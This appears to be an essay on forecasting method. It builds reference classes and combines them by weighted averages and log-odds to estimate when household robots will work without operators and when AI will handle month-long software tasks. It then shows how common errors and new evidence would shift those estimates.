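Each class below has a rule for membership that does not depend on how household robots turn out.

| Class | Members | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised machines | The nine new machines or services for the public in Brooks's 2018 tables on cars and robots, apart from the home robot | 4% |
| Recent learning systems | The four benchmarks scored as percentages in AI Digest's survey for 2025 | 60% |
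| Robots in unprepared places | The two kinds of robot for which Brooks dates both the first showing and practical use | 15% |

The nine promised machines are flying cars, driverless taxis, driverless delivery vans, garages where cars park themselves, tunnels that carry private cars on pallets, dexterous robot hands, robots that help elderly people, robots that bring parcels indoors, and robots as attentive as a dog. In nearly nine years, none has reached the American public in the promised form without people standing by, though this is a judgement because Waymo's taxis come close. Given nine failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 1/11 over nine years. If success is equally likely every year, the chance over four years is 1 − (10/11)^(4/9), or about 4%.

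*Recent learning systems.* During 2025 the failure rate of the best AI system halved 1.9 times on Cybench, 1.5 times on OSWorld, 0.6 times on SWE-bench Verified and 0.4 times on FrontierMath. Figure's robot must cut its failure rate from 44% to 20%, which takes 1.1 halvings. If its maker needs a year to turn the result into a product (judgement), the robot has about 3.3 years to improve. All four rates are fast enough for that, although FrontierMath's is only just so. Four successes out of four give a probability of 5/6, or 83%, by Laplace's rule. A company must also be willing to sell the robot for use without a remote operator, and a 70% chance of that (judgement) lowers the forecast to about 60%.

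The forecast depends heavily on the required success rate. If reviewers had to see 95% of attempts succeed, only two of the four benchmarks would have improved fast enough, and the same steps would give a forecast of 35%.

*Robots in unprepared places.* Robots that map their surroundings took about 30 years to become practical after 1985, and driverless city taxis took 13 years after the 2007 contest. Two arrivals in 43 years of waiting give a 4.7% chance per year, or 17% over four years. If the taxis don't count because Waymo uses remote helpers, there is one arrival in 49 years, and the chance over four years falls to 8%. The table's 15% is close to the higher figure because the helpers advise the cars but do not steer them (judgement). Both technologies in this class eventually succeeded, so the class probably overstates the chance for robots in general.

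### Combining the three numbers

The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. With weights *w* that add up to 1 and probabilities *p*,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃.

Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, chosen by judgement, give a forecast of 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.263, or 26%.

The alternative is to average the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

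L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃/(1 − p₃)), and then P = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Here L = 0.2 × (−3.18) + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.5 × (−1.73) = −1.38, which gives 20%.

Extreme probabilities affect the log-odds result more than the average. If the class of promised machines had given 0.4% instead of 4%, the average would fall by less than a percentage point, but the log-odds result would fall from 20% to 14%. A class that gives exactly 0% makes the log-odds result zero whatever the other classes give. The average suits a forecaster who thinks one of the classes is right but does not know which. Log-odds suit a forecaster who trusts each class's estimate to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, though nine cases are hardly enough for that.

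Weights can come from the tests for a fair class, from track records, or from judgement. Robots in unprepared places get the most weight here because they share a home robot's main difficulties: nobody has arranged their surroundings for them, and their mistakes can hurt people. Cautious forecasts about such robots have also had the better record. The learning systems get less weight because a robot cannot practise as fast as software. The promised machines, such as flying cars, get the least because they have little in common with a robot that folds towels.

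| Weights (promised machines, learning systems, unprepared places) | Average | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 26% | 20% |
| Equal | 26% | 18% |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 41% | 36% |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 14% | 10% |

An enthusiast and a sceptic who accept the same three estimates can therefore reach forecasts of 41% and 10%. A reasonable single forecast is 20% (judgement). This is at the lower end of the main result because the most heavily weighted class contains only successes.

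If the classes or models have made earlier forecasts, the forecaster can use their records to set their weights. The forecaster multiplies the weight of each one by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two models start with equal weight and one gave 4% to an event that the other gave 20%, their weights after the event happens are 0.17 and 0.83.

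### Published forecasts for longer software tasks

The newest forecasts are among the boldest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, from which they inferred that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

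The AI Futures Project no longer relies mainly on time horizons. In August it explained that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would correspond to a fully automated programmer. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. A month-long horizon would therefore be an important result, but it would not settle when AI can replace programmers.

Other forecasts are slower. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. By METR's success curve, an AI that succeeds 50% of the time on month-long tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 17 hours, so the panel's dates for that level of ability would be later still. The April article *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026)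 gives 2027 to 2031 for month-long tasks.

### Three classes for the month-long task

The starting point is the 40-hour horizon of November 2026, a little over 13 months before the end of 2027. Two of the classes divide the models on METR's chart by release date. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The third class contains the numerical predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project found that progress on them ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the forecast from this class assumes that horizons will grow at about 65% of the fast trend's pace.

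| Class | Growth assumed | Horizon at end of 2027 | Chance of at least 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | Tenfold a year | 520 hours | 95% |
| Models before 2024 | Threefold a year | 140 hours | 39% |
| Predictions in *AI 2027* | Doubling every 3.6 months, slowed to 65% | 210 hours | 64% |

To turn a projected horizon into a probability, we need to estimate its error. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in March spanned 3.6 doublings. Such an interval is about four standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about one doubling. The projection of 210 hours is 0.36 doublings above 167 hours, and a normal curve puts 64% of outcomes above 167 hours. The other rows use the same method.

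The 65% is uncertain. It is an average over categories of prediction, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. Using 84% would raise the result for the *AI 2027* class from 64% to 86%.

People who extended recent trends have done best on checkable tests, so the models since 2024 get a weight of 0.5, the *AI 2027* predictions 0.3 and the older models 0.2 (judgement). The weighted average is 75%, or 83% when the averaging is done in log-odds. But someone also has to measure tasks this long, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If there is a 90% chance that METR publishes a usable estimate (judgement), the results fall to 67% and 74%, and a single forecast of 70% is reasonable (judgement).

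The classes are not independent, because the *AI 2027* row also uses METR's newest pace. If that pace is wrong, two of the three rows are wrong, so the 70% is less secure than it would be with three independent sources.

### Four common errors

These mistakes change the home-robot forecast as follows.

| Error | What the forecaster does | Average | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the classes and weights above | 26% | 20% |
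| Changing the question midway | Accepts a robot that a remote operator helps | Over 90% (judgement) | Over 90% (judgement) |
| Choosing the class after the answer | Keeps only the learning systems | 60% | 60% |
| Counting one boom several times | Adds two more lists of the same failures, each with 4% and a weight of 0.2 | 20% | 13% |
| Treating a staged video as a trial | Raises the learning systems to 95% because of the dishwasher film | 37% | 35% |

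*Changing the question midway* has the largest effect, because NEO is already on sale and an operator can guide it through several chores. Brooks shows how easily this happens. He still insists that Waymo's San Francisco service isn't driverless because it relies on remote staff. But he now counts services with remote staff when judging his prediction that no driverless service would reach 50 large US cities before 2028. The change is fair, because he announced it and it makes his prediction easier to refute, but it leaves two meanings of "driverless" in one table.

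The software question can change in the same way. If "tasks that take a month" came to mean real employees' work, the relevant evidence would be the companies' internal figures. Naam calculates that benchmark trends put the best models of 1 September at 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its employees' real tasks. The forecast for the end of 2027 would then be under 5% (judgement).

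Choosing the reference class after settling on an answer can favour either side. Someone impressed by the September trial can keep only the learning systems and forecast 60%, while someone annoyed by the NEO test can keep only the promised machines and forecast 4%, and both can call their number an outside view.

*Counting one boom several times* happens when lists overlap. Brooks's tables have five rows about driverless taxis and three about flying cars. Counting each row as a separate case would raise the number of promised machines from nine to fifteen and lower their estimate from 4% to 3%. That does little harm, but presenting the same failures as three separate classes does much more, as the table shows.

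*Treating a staged video as a trial* is the easiest error with robots. Brooks recalls a 2019 film by a carmaker and a robot company in which a humanoid gets out of a van and leaves a parcel on a doorstep. Seven years later he had seen no plausible demonstration of the full task, bringing a parcel indoors. In October 2026, Token Runner surveyed ten recent videos from six robot makers. Figure stated that the robot was acting autonomously in three of them. Of the rest, one was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and one remained unchecked.

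### What should change the forecasts in 2027

When news arrives, a forecaster should multiply the odds of yes by how many times more likely the news is if the answer is yes than if it is no. A 20% forecast means odds of 1 to 4, so news that is three times as likely if the answer is yes raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. All the ratios below are judgements, and each row starts from the original forecast.

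| News about home robots by the end of 2027 | Ratio | Forecast moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers see a robot do three chores, with 80% success and no operator, in ten unfamiliar homes | 8 | 67% |
| A maker reports 80% success in its own trial and counts every attempt | 3 | 43% |
| 1X stops offering remote experts because owners no longer need them | 2 | 33% |
| Another impressive film appears, with no count of attempts | 1 | 20% |
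| No trial with counted attempts gets above 65% | 0.5 | 11% |
| A home robot seriously injures someone and regulators stop sales | 0.4 | 9% |

Outside reviewers' results count for more than the maker's own, as they did for earlier demonstrations.

| News about long software tasks | Ratio | Forecast moves from 70% to |
|---|---|---|
| METR puts a public model at 100 hours or more by the end of April 2027 | 4 | 90% |
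| Leading companies agree to slow their releases | 0.5 | 54% |
| METR says that it can no longer measure tasks this long | 0.4 | 48% |
| The best public model is still below 60 hours at the end of June 2027 | 0.2 | 32% |

The horizon would be about 110 hours at the end of April at the tenfold pace and about 65 hours at the threefold pace, so the spring estimates should help show which of METR's two periods is the better guide. Even a 60-hour horizon in June would leave some chance, since a model would then need one and a half more doublings in six months, which is slightly slower than the pace METR measured most recently.
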